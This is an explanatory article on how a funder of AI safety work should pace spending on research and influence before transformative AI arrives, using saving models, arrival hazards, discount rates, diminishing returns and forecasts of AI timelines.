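# When to spend on AI safety research and influence if transformative AI may arrive soon

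## The funder's choice between spending now and saving

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, uses much the same definition but adds the agricultural revolution to the comparison. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and its arrival may not go well. A philanthropist who wants to improve the odds can fund work on the problem today, or invest the money and fund more work in a few years. The risk of waiting is that the AI arrives first, when it may be too late for the larger sum to fund anything useful.

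A funder must therefore decide how quickly to spend before a deadline whose date nobody knows. A small literature addresses this problem using mathematics from the economics of saving, though many of its numbers are guesses. Most of it uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly AI that can do the intellectual work that people do. For a funder, AGI and transformative AI usually refer to the same event, but the difference matters when comparing forecasts.

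### Who decides, and what the money buys

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, start from a single funder who controls all the money earmarked for reducing the risks of AI. In reality many funders hold it, but it helps to know what would be best before asking who should do it. Money that the funder keeps earns a return, r, which is the yearly growth of invested capital. If M is the capital, and x_R and x_I are the yearly amounts that go to research and to influence, then

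dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

or in words: capital grows by its return and shrinks by what the funder spends. The spending rate is the share of capital that goes out in a year, and when it equals r the capital stays level. Cook and Corlouer estimated that in 2022 funders concerned with AI risk were spending at most 3% a year out of at least $4 billion. On the lower figure for capital, that is no more than $120 million a year.

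The funder does not know when transformative AI will arrive but has a timeline, p(t), which is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates. The timeline determines the arrival hazard, h, which is the chance per year that the AI arrives given that it has not yet done so. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose the timeline gives each of the next ten years a 10% chance. The hazard in the first year is 10%. If five years pass without an arrival, only half of the original probability remains, so the hazard in the sixth year is 10% out of 50%, or 20%. A funder can therefore become more hurried with each year that passes without an arrival, even if they learn nothing else.

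The funder can spend on research or on influence. Research spending adds to the research stock, R, which is the accumulated knowledge, skilled people and tools for making AI safe. An example is two years' salary for a team learning to detect whether an AI model conceals its aims from its developers. Influence spending adds to the influence stock, I, which is the accumulated ability to affect how AI is developed, deployed and governed. An example is a grant to a policy group that drafts a law requiring companies to test their systems before release and argues for it in the legislature.

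Cook and Corlouer define research as whatever would help make AGI a success if the funder already had complete control of the system, and influence as the degree of control the funder actually has. A safety technique does no good if the company that builds the first transformative system ignores it, and a seat on that company's board is of limited use to someone who has no technique to recommend. Many grants buy some of each, so when Cook and Corlouer sorted the AI grants of Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field, they had to split individual grants between the two categories. They arrived at about $132 million for research and $111 million for influence since 2015, but call the sorting very rough. Costs also vary widely. They estimate that one person who recruits and organises others costs on the order of $100,000 a year, while an investment in an AI company large enough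 to sway its decisions might cost $100 million.

The distinction matters for timing because research and influence lose value in different ways. A research result may still be useful in ten years, unless AI systems have changed so much that it no longer applies. Influence over one developer can lose its value when a competitor overtakes that developer.

### One grant, two dates

The following example, which does not come from a published model, illustrates the simplest version of the choice. A funder has 100 units of money and will make a single grant, either today or in five years. Invested money returns 7% a year. Each unit does the same amount of good if spent at any time before transformative AI arrives, and none if spent afterwards.

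The grant made today is worth 100. If the funder saves the money instead, it grows to 100 × 1.07⁵, or about 140, in five years, but the funder can use it only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. If q is the chance that it arrives within those five years, the expected value of saving is (1 − q) × 140, which is less than 100 when q exceeds 1 − 100/140, or about 29%.

Saving can be the worse choice even if transformative AI is less likely than not to arrive within five years. At q = 50%, the saved grant has an expected value of 70, compared with 100 if spent now, because a 40% gain does not make up for an even chance of losing everything.

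The break-even chance for a return r and a wait of T years is 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵀ. It is quite sensitive to both:

| Yearly return | Wait of 2 years | Wait of 5 years | Wait of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 22% | 39% |
| 7% | 13% | 29% | 49% |
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| 20% | 31% | 60% | 84% |

The bottom row is included because Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder's capital was growing at 20% a year in 2022 and would slow to 8.5%, about the historical return on shares in large American companies. They based the 20% on the growth in money committed to effective altruism, the movement that then supplied most AI safety funding, from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. Of the later sum, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Without that fortune, the same calculation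 gives growth of 6 or 7% a year, so 7% is a fair figure for the example. The episode also shows that r is uncertain, since saved capital can be lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What the simple case leaves out

The first omission is diminishing returns. If the best projects get money first, a grant of 140 buys less than 1.4 times as much progress as a grant of 100. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's research spending raises that year's progress by only 23%. On that guess, the saved 140 buys about 11% more than the 100 would have bought today, and the break-even chance falls from 29% to about 10%. But if the first money spent in any year does the most good, the funder should spread spending over several years. The choice is then about the whole schedule of spending rather than one grant.

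However, the more value early research and influence lose before the AI arrives, the better waiting looks. The example leaves out this fading. It counts today's grant at its full 100 even if the AI arrives decades from now, when a friendly official will have retired and the research may concern systems that nobody builds any more.

The choice between spending now and saving also depends on how much other funders will give. A funder who expects billions in new funding to enter the field in three years has reason to spend before then, while good projects still lack support. If they expect existing donors to leave, they have reason to save some money for later.

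Finally, the example assumes that money becomes worthless the day AI arrives, which may be too bleak. If things go tolerably well, the funder might still have good uses for a fortune. If saved money kept a quarter of its usefulness after arrival, the break-even chance would rise from 29% to about 38%, because unspent money would no longer be a total loss. One of the main disagreements among funders is whether a quarter is too high or far too low.

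### How the question arose

Toby Ord in 2014 and Owen Cotton-Barratt in 2015 wrote early papers on when work to reduce such risks does the most good. A few years later, discussion among philanthropists shifted towards giving later. In 2020, Sjir Hoeijmakers and Michael Dickens argued that a donor who discounts the future only slightly should mostly invest now and give later. The economist Philip Trammell worked out a spending schedule for such a "patient philanthropist", assuming a constant interest rate and diminishing returns to giving.

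Saving is harder to justify when transformative AI may arrive soon. In 2021, Dickens built an uncertain date for AGI into a spending model, and a year later Cook and Corlouer built a larger model that separates research from influence. In 2026, as AI advanced quickly, a dispute involving the philosopher William MacAskill and the grants platform Manifund arose over whether money will still be useful once transformative AI is near.

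### When forecasters expect arrival

The result in the two-date example depends on a single number, the chance that transformative AI arrives while the funder waits. Forecasters' estimates of that chance differ enormously, partly because they are forecasting different things.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question on when the first "general AI system" will be announced. In late October 2026, the median answer of about 1,900 forecasters was November 2030. A system counts if it passes an adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car from instructions, and does well at programming problems and multiple-choice questions. These criteria are demanding, but a system might meet them without being transformative. The median has also shifted, from June 2033 a year earlier.

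A less popular Metaculus question, *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), had a median forecast of February 2039 in November 2025, more than five years later than the median for general AI at about the same time. Some of the gap presumably reflects a delay between building a capable machine and remaking the economy with it. But only 156 people had answered the question, and they may be a different group from those who forecast general AI.

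The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In the survey, AGI means a product on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the expert median to somewhere in the late 2050s.

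The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the other end. It forecasts when "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, put Daniel Kokotajlo's median at December 2030 and Eli Lifland's at January 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both about a year and a half closer, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly closer again and clarified that the dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A funder who thinks that governments or companies may slow it down should expect arrival somewhat later. By early October 2026 the AI Futures Project had published no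 newer timelines update.

| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Metaculus | Transformative AI | November 2025 | February 2039 | February 2030 to May 2058 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
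| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2026 | about mid-2033 | |

Forecasts for two earlier milestones often appear in these discussions but do not belong in the table. Metaculus's median of September 2027 is for "weakly general AI", a much lower standard that includes a simpler Turing test and a school mathematics exam. The AI Futures Project's April medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland are for an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group treats this as an intermediate stage.

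A funder's deadline is the last date on which a grant can still change the outcome. That date may come before AI has changed the economy much, so the AGI dates are probably closer to it than the later date for transformative AI.

There is little reason to put much trust in any of these forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of predictions from several kinds of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then later to the end of 2030, and then earlier again. The experts on the panel may be underestimating the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median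 was 3.4 hours, and the research organisation METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

In the two-date example, the funder should spend now if the chance of AI arriving within five years, by late 2031, is above the break-even point of 29%. On the Metaculus forecast for general AI, or on Kokotajlo's, that chance is above one half, so the funder should spend now. Lifland's median alone does not settle the matter, since it is consistent with a chance above or below 29%. The expert panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, so on their view saving is clearly better. A funder who gives the panel and Metaculus equal weight gets a chance of between 27% and 37% by late 2031. That range includes the break-even point, so the decision would depend on factors that the example leaves out.

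## How discount rates and the chance of early arrival set the spending rate

The two-date example concerned a single grant, but a funder who can spend every year has to choose a spending rate. The best rate depends on four yearly percentages, which are easy to confuse, partly because people call three of them "the discount rate".

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. Someone with a pure time preference would rather spare one person a migraine today than spare another the same migraine next year, even if both outcomes were certain. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) cites a survey of 377 donors in the effective altruism movement, of whom 44% reported a pure time preference rate of zero and 10% reported a rate of 5% a year or more.

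The discount rate, d, is the yearly rate at which the value of later success falls for reasons other than the arrival of AI. A funder with no pure time preference still needs one, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come before transformative AI, in which case work on AI safety will have achieved nothing. The arrival of AI, whose hazard rate is h, ends the period in which spending can contribute to success, but doesn't make success less valuable. Both d and h favour spending early, while the return on invested money, r, favours waiting.

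### The argument for patience

Philip Trammell made the best-known argument for a low discount rate. Its shortest version is a forum post, *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell 2018), where RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference".

The argument assumes a funder who values welfare equally whenever it occurs. Most people are impatient, and their impatience helps to set the return on capital. In Trammell's illustration, investors will give up a dollar today only in exchange for $1.07 next year. Five of the extra seven cents make up for people getting richer, since each dollar then adds less to their welfare, and the other two make up for impatience. A funder who doesn't share the impatience can therefore do about 2% more good by investing for a year and then giving.

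Trammell's argument extends from one year to many only if the cost of doing good rises more slowly than the 7% return over the long run. The cost of helping the world's poorest people, for example, might at first rise by more than 7% a year, while their countries develop quickly. But the cost of doing good can't outpace the return for ever, because the funder can always give the money to ordinary investors instead, and the cost of helping them rises by only 5% a year. Over a century, a gap of 2% a year multiplies the good the money does by about seven.

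The last premise is that the funder can keep investing and still be able to spend the money later. Taken literally, the argument then implies that nobody should ever give anything away. Trammell answers that the opportunity to invest on these terms must end at some point, perhaps because a government seizes the fund, good investments run out, or the world is about to end. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) later developed the argument into a model in which the return, the cost of doing good and the discount rate can all change over time.

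Critics have questioned whether the gap favours long waits. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, compares two uses of $10 billion. Given now to charities that save a life for at most $5,500, it saves at least 1.8 million lives. Invested at 7% for a hundred years, it grows to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the larger sum would save fewer than 1.2 million. Trammell replied that his argument is compatible with this result. It implies only that some future date, not necessarily a hundred years away, is probably a better time to give than today, provided that the people the funder wants to help are impatient or care too little about their descendants.

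If AI has a high chance of arriving each year, a funder can't count on being able to wait for a better date to spend. In an interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…*), Trammell described a calculation in which, after 279 years of investment, giving the money to investors in rich countries would do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. If AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year and money is useless afterwards, the chance of getting that far is less than 1 in 4,000. Even over a single year, a 3% chance of losing everything outweighs a 2% gain from waiting. On Trammell's figures, and ignoring diminishing returns, spending now does more good than waiting once the median arrival date is less than about 35 years away.

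Trammell accepted the point in the interview. He said that if transformative AI is coming soon, funders have an important, short-lived opportunity to spend and shouldn't miss it. He added that waiting could be a mistake even without a catastrophe, because AI might make everyone so rich that philanthropists have nothing left to fix. He thought the choice became ambiguous again if arrival is more than about a decade away, because an even better opportunity might turn up in the meantime.

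A simpler reason the argument doesn't settle the matter for AI safety is that it applies to spending that improves people's lives almost immediately, and not to research, as Trammell clarified in an edit to his post. Shareholders' impatience helps determine how fast the cost of making people better off rises, but it has no such connection with the cost of a research result. A funder of AI safety therefore needs a model in which the benefit comes when AI arrives.

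### The base case

The model that follows is an illustration, like the two-date example, and makes four assumptions:

- The arrival hazard is constant at h.
- Spending at a yearly rate x adds x^η to the research stock each year, and the stock never loses value. The returns exponent, η, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly returns diminish: the closer it is to 0, the less an extra dollar adds in a year when the funder already spends a lot.
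- If AI arrives at time T, the benefit is proportional to the size of the research stock at that moment, multiplied by e^(−dT) to allow for other catastrophes.
- Money that the funder hasn't spent by then is worthless.

Consider one unit of research that the funder adds at time s. It is useful in every future in which AI arrives after s. With a constant hazard, the probability of arrival in a short interval dt around time t is h e^(−ht) dt, so the expected value of the unit is

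∫ h e^(−(h+d)t) dt, from t = s to ∞, = [h/(h + d)] × e^(−(h+d)s)

The fraction in front is the same for every s, so it does not affect timing. Timing depends on h + d, the yearly rate at which a unit of research loses expected value while the funder delays it.

The funder wants to make the total value of all the research as large as possible without spending more than the available capital, M. At the best schedule there is nothing to gain by moving a dollar from one date to another. A dollar saved until time s becomes e^(rs) dollars, and each of them adds η x(s)^(η−1) units of research, whose value has fallen by a factor of e^(−(h+d)s). The product of these three terms must therefore be the same at every date:

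e^(rs) × η x(s)^(η−1) × e^(−(h+d)s) = constant

Solving for x(s) shows that spending changes at a constant yearly rate, g:

g = (r − h − d)/(1 − η)

It remains to find where spending starts. A stream of payments that begins at x(0) and grows at g costs x(0)/(r − g) in today's money when capital earns r. Setting this equal to M gives the initial spending rate:

x(0)/M = r − g = (h + d − ηr)/(1 − η)

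Capital also grows or shrinks at rate g, so the funder spends the same share of it every year as long as h, d and r do not change.

Trammell derives the same formula for a household deciding how quickly to spend its savings. His γ is 1 − η here, and his δ is h + d. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* applies the formula to philanthropists and traces it to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. In that work, η is the elasticity of marginal utility, so copying values of η from one formula to the other will give the wrong answer.

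A funder facing an arrival hazard is even more like a person who doesn't know how long they will live. Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that such a person, if they cannot buy insurance, should add the yearly chance of dying to their discount rate. A few years later, Robert Merton derived rules for lifetime saving under which people consume a constant share of their wealth. The funder's problem differs in that a person enjoys consumption immediately, while research pays off only on arrival. The mathematics is still the same because research in the base case keeps its full value until then, but the answer would change for influence that fades.

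### What each term does

Raising h or d by one percentage point raises the spending rate by 1/(1 − η) points, or about 1.4 points if η is 0.3, as Cook and Corlouer guessed for research. The two rates have the same effect because unspent money can no longer help after an early arrival or an earlier catastrophe.

A small yearly risk of extinction doesn't change the spending rate much by itself. When Wiblin and colleagues asked Trammell about a 1% yearly risk, he answered that if nobody could reduce it, it would only add one percentage point to the discount rate. He suggested that people feel they should hurry because they assume that a high risk also gives them a chance to reduce it. Many people who worry about AI think both that the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is well above 1% and that work done beforehand can change the outcome.

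In the formula for the initial spending rate, the return has a negative sign, so a higher return lowers the rate. A higher return has two opposing effects. It rewards waiting, but it also makes the funder richer in later years, so they can afford to spend more today. The first effect is stronger when η is between 0 and 1. In models of household saving, economists usually assume that the value of extra consumption falls more steeply, in which case a higher return makes people spend more today.

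The sign of g determines whether yearly spending rises or falls. If r is greater than h + d, money grows faster than its expected usefulness shrinks, so the funder should spend more each year. If h + d is greater, yearly spending should start high and decline. The term 1 − η determines how steeply spending rises or falls. When returns diminish slowly, η is close to 1, and the funder can concentrate spending in the best years with little loss of impact.

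### From a median date to a spending rate

Forecasters usually give a median arrival date rather than a hazard rate. If the hazard rate h is constant and the median is m years away, the chance that AI has not arrived after m years is e^(−hm). This chance is one half by definition, so h = ln 2/m, or about 0.69/m. The table below uses a 7% return, a 1% discount rate and an η of 0.3.

| Median wait | Hazard (h) | Share of capital to spend per year | Yearly change in spending | Capital left out of 100 after 5 years without arrival |
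|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 23.1% | 31% | −24% | 29 |
| 6 years | 11.6% | 15% | −8% | 67 |
| 12 years | 5.8% | 7% | about 0% | 102 |
| 24 years | 2.9% | 3% | +4% | 125 |

These are continuous rates, so the totals over a full year are slightly lower. With a median of three years, the chance of arrival in the first year is 21% rather than 23%, and the funder spends about 28% of the starting capital rather than 31%.

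Daniel Kokotajlo's latest median implies a wait of about three years, and Eli Lifland's implies a little more than six. The expert panel's median of 2050, taken without adjustment, implies 24 years. The Metaculus median for a general AI system is about four years away, which gives a spending rate of 23%. The forecasts in the previous section therefore give spending rates that differ by a factor of ten or more, far more than any reasonable disagreement about returns would produce.

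The base case calls for much faster spending now than it would have in 2022. When Cook and Corlouer wrote that year, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, about 18 years away. With that median, the base case gives a spending rate of about 4%, not far above the 3% or less that they estimated funders were spending. Their own model recommended more, but in the base case with Metaculus's timelines, spending 3% would have been roughly right in 2022 and much too slow in 2026.

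### When the return is high

For a funder with a 24-year median, raising the return from 5% to 10% lowers the best spending rate from 3.4% to 1.3%, and a 13% return lowers it to zero. The best rate for a funder with a six-year median is much less sensitive to the return. A 20% return lowers it only from 15% to 9%, and it reaches zero at a return of about 42%.

In general, the spending rate reaches zero when r = (h + d)/η, and at or above that value of r no schedule is best. Waiting t years multiplies the money by e^(rt), but because of diminishing returns it multiplies the research the money can buy by only e^(ηrt). Waiting also reduces the expected value of each unit of research, multiplying it by e^(−(h+d)t). If ηr is greater than h + d, waiting longer always increases the expected value of the research the money can buy. As Trammell notes for the household, a lower spending rate is then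 always better than a higher one, except that a rate of zero is worst because the money is never spent.

This does not justify waiting for ever, because the return can't realistically stay constant. A fund that grew at 13% a year indefinitely would come to own most of the economy. A high return that lasts only a few years, such as the one some funders expect from shares in AI companies, is a reason to delay some spending for those years.

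In Cook and Corlouer's full model, by contrast, the best spending rate fell when they assumed that the funder's capital would grow more slowly. This is probably because the chance of success in their model isn't proportional to the research stock, but rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A funder who expects to be rich can spend heavily to reach the steep part, while a poorer one may do better to save. The negative effect of r is therefore less certain than the positive effect of h.

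### When the hazard itself is uncertain

Suppose a funder who has read several forecasts gives even odds to a hazard of 30% a year and a hazard of 3% a year, for an average of 16.5%. If five years pass without an arrival, the funder should think the lower hazard more likely than before. The chance of five years without an arrival is 22% under the higher hazard and 86% under the lower one, so the probability of the higher hazard drops from 50% to 21%, and the average hazard falls to about 8.6%.

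Here the hazard falls over time, because the funder is unsure how close AI is and each year without its arrival is evidence that it is far off. In the previous section's ten-year timeline, the hazard rose because the funder was certain that AI would arrive within the decade.

An uncertain hazard therefore calls for a spending rate that starts high and then falls. How high is another matter. It is tempting to put the average of 16.5% into the base-case formula, which gives a spending rate of 22%. But the formula assumes that the hazard will stay at 16.5% for ever, and this funder knows that their estimate will fall if AI doesn't arrive. Repeating the derivation with both possibilities in it gives much lower rates:

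| Years without arrival | Probability that the hazard is 30% | Average hazard | Best spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 37% | 12.9% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 6% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

If the funder knew that the hazard was 30%, they would spend 41% of their capital a year, and if they knew it was 3%, they would spend 2.7%. If they don't know which is right, the best rate is much closer to 2.7%. This is because, if the hazard is 3%, saved money can grow for decades and still be useful, and spending it all in the first few years would give up that growth.

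The median wait in this example is almost exactly six years. A funder with the same median but a constant hazard should spend 15% a year, twice as much. To set a spending rate, a funder therefore needs to know both the median date and how much probability lies in the distant future.

The Metaculus forecast follows a somewhat similar pattern, with a hazard that falls over time. Its quartiles imply an average hazard of about 20% a year until March 2028, 15% from then until November 2030, and 12% from then until October 2036. A funder who trusts this forecast should start with a spending rate somewhat below the 23% that the median alone suggests, and should expect to slow down if transformative AI doesn't arrive. The expert panel's answers imply a rising hazard, a little under 2% a year until 2039 and about 2.6% a year over the following decade, which is a reason to save now and spend faster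 later. Funders will also learn from evidence other than whether transformative AI has arrived. For example, if AI systems improve faster than expected, funders should raise their estimate of the hazard.

### How large d should be

Cook and Corlouer set the discount rate, d, at 2% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.5% to 5%. At 2%, success in 2100 was worth 21% as much as success in 2022. They meant the rate to cover existential risks other than AI, lesser catastrophes that would make work on AI useless, and unknown risks. Little research went into the estimate. Cook, who supplied the model's inputs, wrote that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes only five minutes.

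A reader of the model's Effective Altruism Forum post objected that 2% a year was far too high for risks other than AI. The objection looks strong if d covers only human extinction. A constant risk of 2% a year adds up to an 86% chance of catastrophe within a century, and even 0.5% a year adds up to 39%. The 2% figure is easier to defend if d also includes wars and economic collapses that humanity would survive but AI safety organisations would not. But many such events would also delay AI, giving the survivors time to start again.

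In the base case, the answer matters a great deal to funders with long timelines and hardly at all to those with short ones:

| Discount rate (d) | Median of 3 years | Median of 6 years | Median of 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 31% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 31% | 15% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 33% | 16% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 37% | 21% | 8.3% |

If the median forecast for transformative AI is 24 years away, moving from one end of Cook and Corlouer's range to the other more than quadruples the spending rate. If the median is three years away, the same move raises the rate by about a fifth, so a funder who expects AI that soon has little reason to spend time choosing a value within the range.

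*Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* gives three reasons why a philanthropist's resources might become worthless: existential catastrophe, expropriation, and value drift, in which a donor or their successors stop caring about the original purpose. It also suggests inferring a philanthropist's total discount rate from financial markets, by starting with the rate of ordinary investors and adjusting for how philanthropists differ from them. The largest adjustment may be for impatience, which is hard to measure.

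Research the funder has already paid for keeps its value after expropriation or value drift, but not after a catastrophe. Even so, in the base case, a 1% yearly chance of losing the whole fund has the same effect as adding a percentage point to d, and raises the spending rate by 1.4 points. Losing 1% of the fund every year, for instance to a tax, has the same effect as lowering the return by a point, and raises the spending rate by only 0.4 points. A funder whose wealth is in a single volatile company should therefore worry more about a sudden collapse than about a steady loss of the same average size.

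Cook and Corlouer also suggest raising d to account for the chance that someone else solves the problem. This makes some sense, because if a university laboratory finds a reliable way to make AI safe, the funder's research will no longer affect the outcome, just as it wouldn't after a catastrophe. A 3% yearly chance of someone else solving the problem would add about four percentage points to the spending rate.

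However, Cook and Corlouer call this approach unrealistic because it assumes the solution takes the funder by surprise. Research by others usually makes visible progress, so the funder can move money to the parts of the problem that remain. If somebody else solved the problem, the funder could also use its savings for other good causes, which might not be possible after a catastrophe. Raising d ignores that difference and so exaggerates the case for spending quickly.

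## Diminishing returns and success that comes only past a threshold

The spending rates in the base case depend on Cook and Corlouer's guesses for the returns exponent, η. They guessed 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending multiplies progress by 2^0.3, a gain of 23%. For influence, whose costs vary widely, they guessed 0.2, which gives a gain of 15%. Both guesses are uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.1 to 0.6 for research and 0.1 to 0.5 for influence.

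A low exponent means a few projects produce most of the value. At 0.3, the best fifth of a year's research spending produces about 60% of the year's progress.

### Why diminishing returns spread spending out

Suppose a funder has $100 million for research. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, spending it all in one year adds 100^0.3, or about 4, units of research. Spending $10 million a year for ten years adds about 2 units a year, or 20 in total. The same money buys five times as much research when spread out, provided that AI doesn't arrive before the later payments.

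Suppose the funder divides the money between this year and next, with a 20% chance that AI arrives in between. Ignoring interest, the best plan is to spend 0.8^(1/(1 − η)) times as much next year as this year. The share spent this year is then 58% if the exponent η is 0.3, 64% if it is 0.6, and 90% if it is 0.9. The more slowly returns diminish, the more the funder should spend this year.

With long timelines, the effect reverses. In the base case, raising η from 0.15 to 0.45 raises the spending rate from 27% to 38% if the median arrival date is three years away, but lowers it from 3.3% to 1.3% if it is 24 years away. A funder with long timelines does best to spend in later years, and milder diminishing returns let them put more money there.

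Cook and Corlouer multiplied their guessed exponents by 0.5 and 1.5, and found that milder diminishing returns called for faster spending. They thought this unsurprising, but a higher exponent also changes how much research the money buys. At an exponent of 0.45, $100 million spent in a year buys about 8 units of research instead of 4. This in effect makes the funder richer, and in their model richer funders spend faster for a separate reason, which comes from the success curve described below.

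### When existing research changes the price of more

The cost of progress may also depend on how much research already exists. Leaving out the fading of old results, Cook and Corlouer's equation for the research stock is

dR/dt = x^η × R^α

where x is yearly research spending. If α is 0.5, doubling the stock makes the same spending 41% more productive. This might happen if early work breaks a large problem into parts that many people can tackle in parallel, or if it attracts better researchers. If α is −0.5, doubling the stock makes spending 29% less productive. The field might come to depend on a few problems that must be solved in sequence and that few people can solve, or newcomers might need longer to learn what others have done. Cook and Corlouer set α to zero for research because they did not know which effect was stronger.

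In the paper, values of 0.5 and −0.5 both led to faster early spending than zero did. The paper describes the result for parallel research as the less surprising of the two and leaves the result for serial research to later work.

The equation suggests a possible explanation. If research doesn't fade, the stock depends only on the total effort so far, where each year's effort is x^η. With α at −0.5 and no research to begin with, the stock is proportional to total effort to the power of two thirds, so the earliest effort adds the most. A funder who postpones that effort risks not having done the most productive work if transformative AI arrives early, which is a good reason to start fast.

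With α at 0.5, the stock grows as the square of total effort. The earliest effort then adds the least, which by itself is a reason to start slowly, so the parallel result is the more puzzling of the two. It may arise because a positive α makes every dollar buy more once the stock exceeds one unit, which again makes the funder effectively richer. Both explanations are conjectures about the full model, which also includes influence and fading.

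Serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, may also take a minimum amount of time, however much the funder spends. Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* (2022) illustrates this with a toy model of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In the model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people are hired.

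In Cook and Corlouer's equation, by contrast, enough money can always buy the missing research. A funder who believes the toy model and expects AI within ten years can't buy a full solution with any amount of money, and can only spend in the hope that AI arrives later.

Soares thinks theoretical work is the hardest to divide among people working in parallel, because it may need new concepts and even a new generation of researchers. He thinks observing how existing AI systems behave is easier to divide. One reader objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as the speed of technical progress in wartime suggests. Another replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knew what solving it would involve even in principle. The disagreement matters to funders because it affects how much of the remaining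 work money can speed up.

### The S-shaped success curve

More research doesn't necessarily raise the chance of success in proportion. A half-finished method for controlling a dangerous AI system might be nearly useless, and the last improvement to one that already works might add little. Cook and Corlouer therefore combine research and influence into a single number, preparedness (S), and make the chance of success an S-shaped function of it:

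Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

Here S₀ is the preparedness at which success has an even chance, and l is the steepness of the curve. One way to read the formula is that success requires some fixed amount of preparedness, but nobody knows how much. Q is then the probability that the funder has built enough preparedness.

Cook and Corlouer guessed that the chance of success would be 10% if AGI arrived that year, with a steepness of 0.15. These inputs apply only to worlds in which preparation makes a difference. Allowing for the possibility that AI will go well, or badly, whatever anyone does would change the estimated overall chance of success but not the best spending schedule.

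If the chance of success starts at 10%, adding 5 units of preparedness raises it to about 19%. The next two additions of 5 units raise it to 33% and then 51%, so the gains grow from 9 to 14 to 18 percentage points. A fourth addition adds almost as much as the third, but after that the gains shrink, and the sixth adds only about 8 points.

Reaching an even chance from 10% takes 14.6 units. In a simplified version of the model, where preparedness consists only of research that never fades and α is zero, the time and money required are:

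| Yearly spending | Years to reach an even chance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7.3 | $73 million |
| $100 million | 3.7 | $370 million |
| $1 billion | 1.8 | $1.8 billion |

The dollar amounts are not realistic estimates, because they depend on guessed inputs and leave out influence. The ratios are more informative. With an exponent of 0.3, halving the time takes ten times the yearly spending and five times the total money, so mostly only wealthy funders can afford to work that much faster.

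### Why richer funders should hurry

The S-shaped curve also changes the choice between a single grant now and one in five years, for which the break-even chance of arrival was 29%. The table below repeats the calculation for four funders who start from a 10% chance of success. It assumes every unit of preparedness costs the same, so that only the shape of the curve matters.

| Units the money buys today | Chance of success if spent today | Chance if saved and AI has not yet arrived | Break-even chance of arrival |
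|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 32% |
| 10 | 33% | 48% | 38% |
| 20 | 69% | 88% | 24% |
| 30 | 91% | 98% | 8% |

The funder who can buy 10 units has the strongest reason to save, because five years of growth would move them up the steepest part of the curve. The funder who can buy 30 units could pass the steep part today, so waiting would gain them little. It would also leave the chance of success at 10% if AI arrived early, so they should spend now even if an early arrival is fairly unlikely. For the poorest funder, the curve is almost straight, and the break-even chance is close to that of the simple case.

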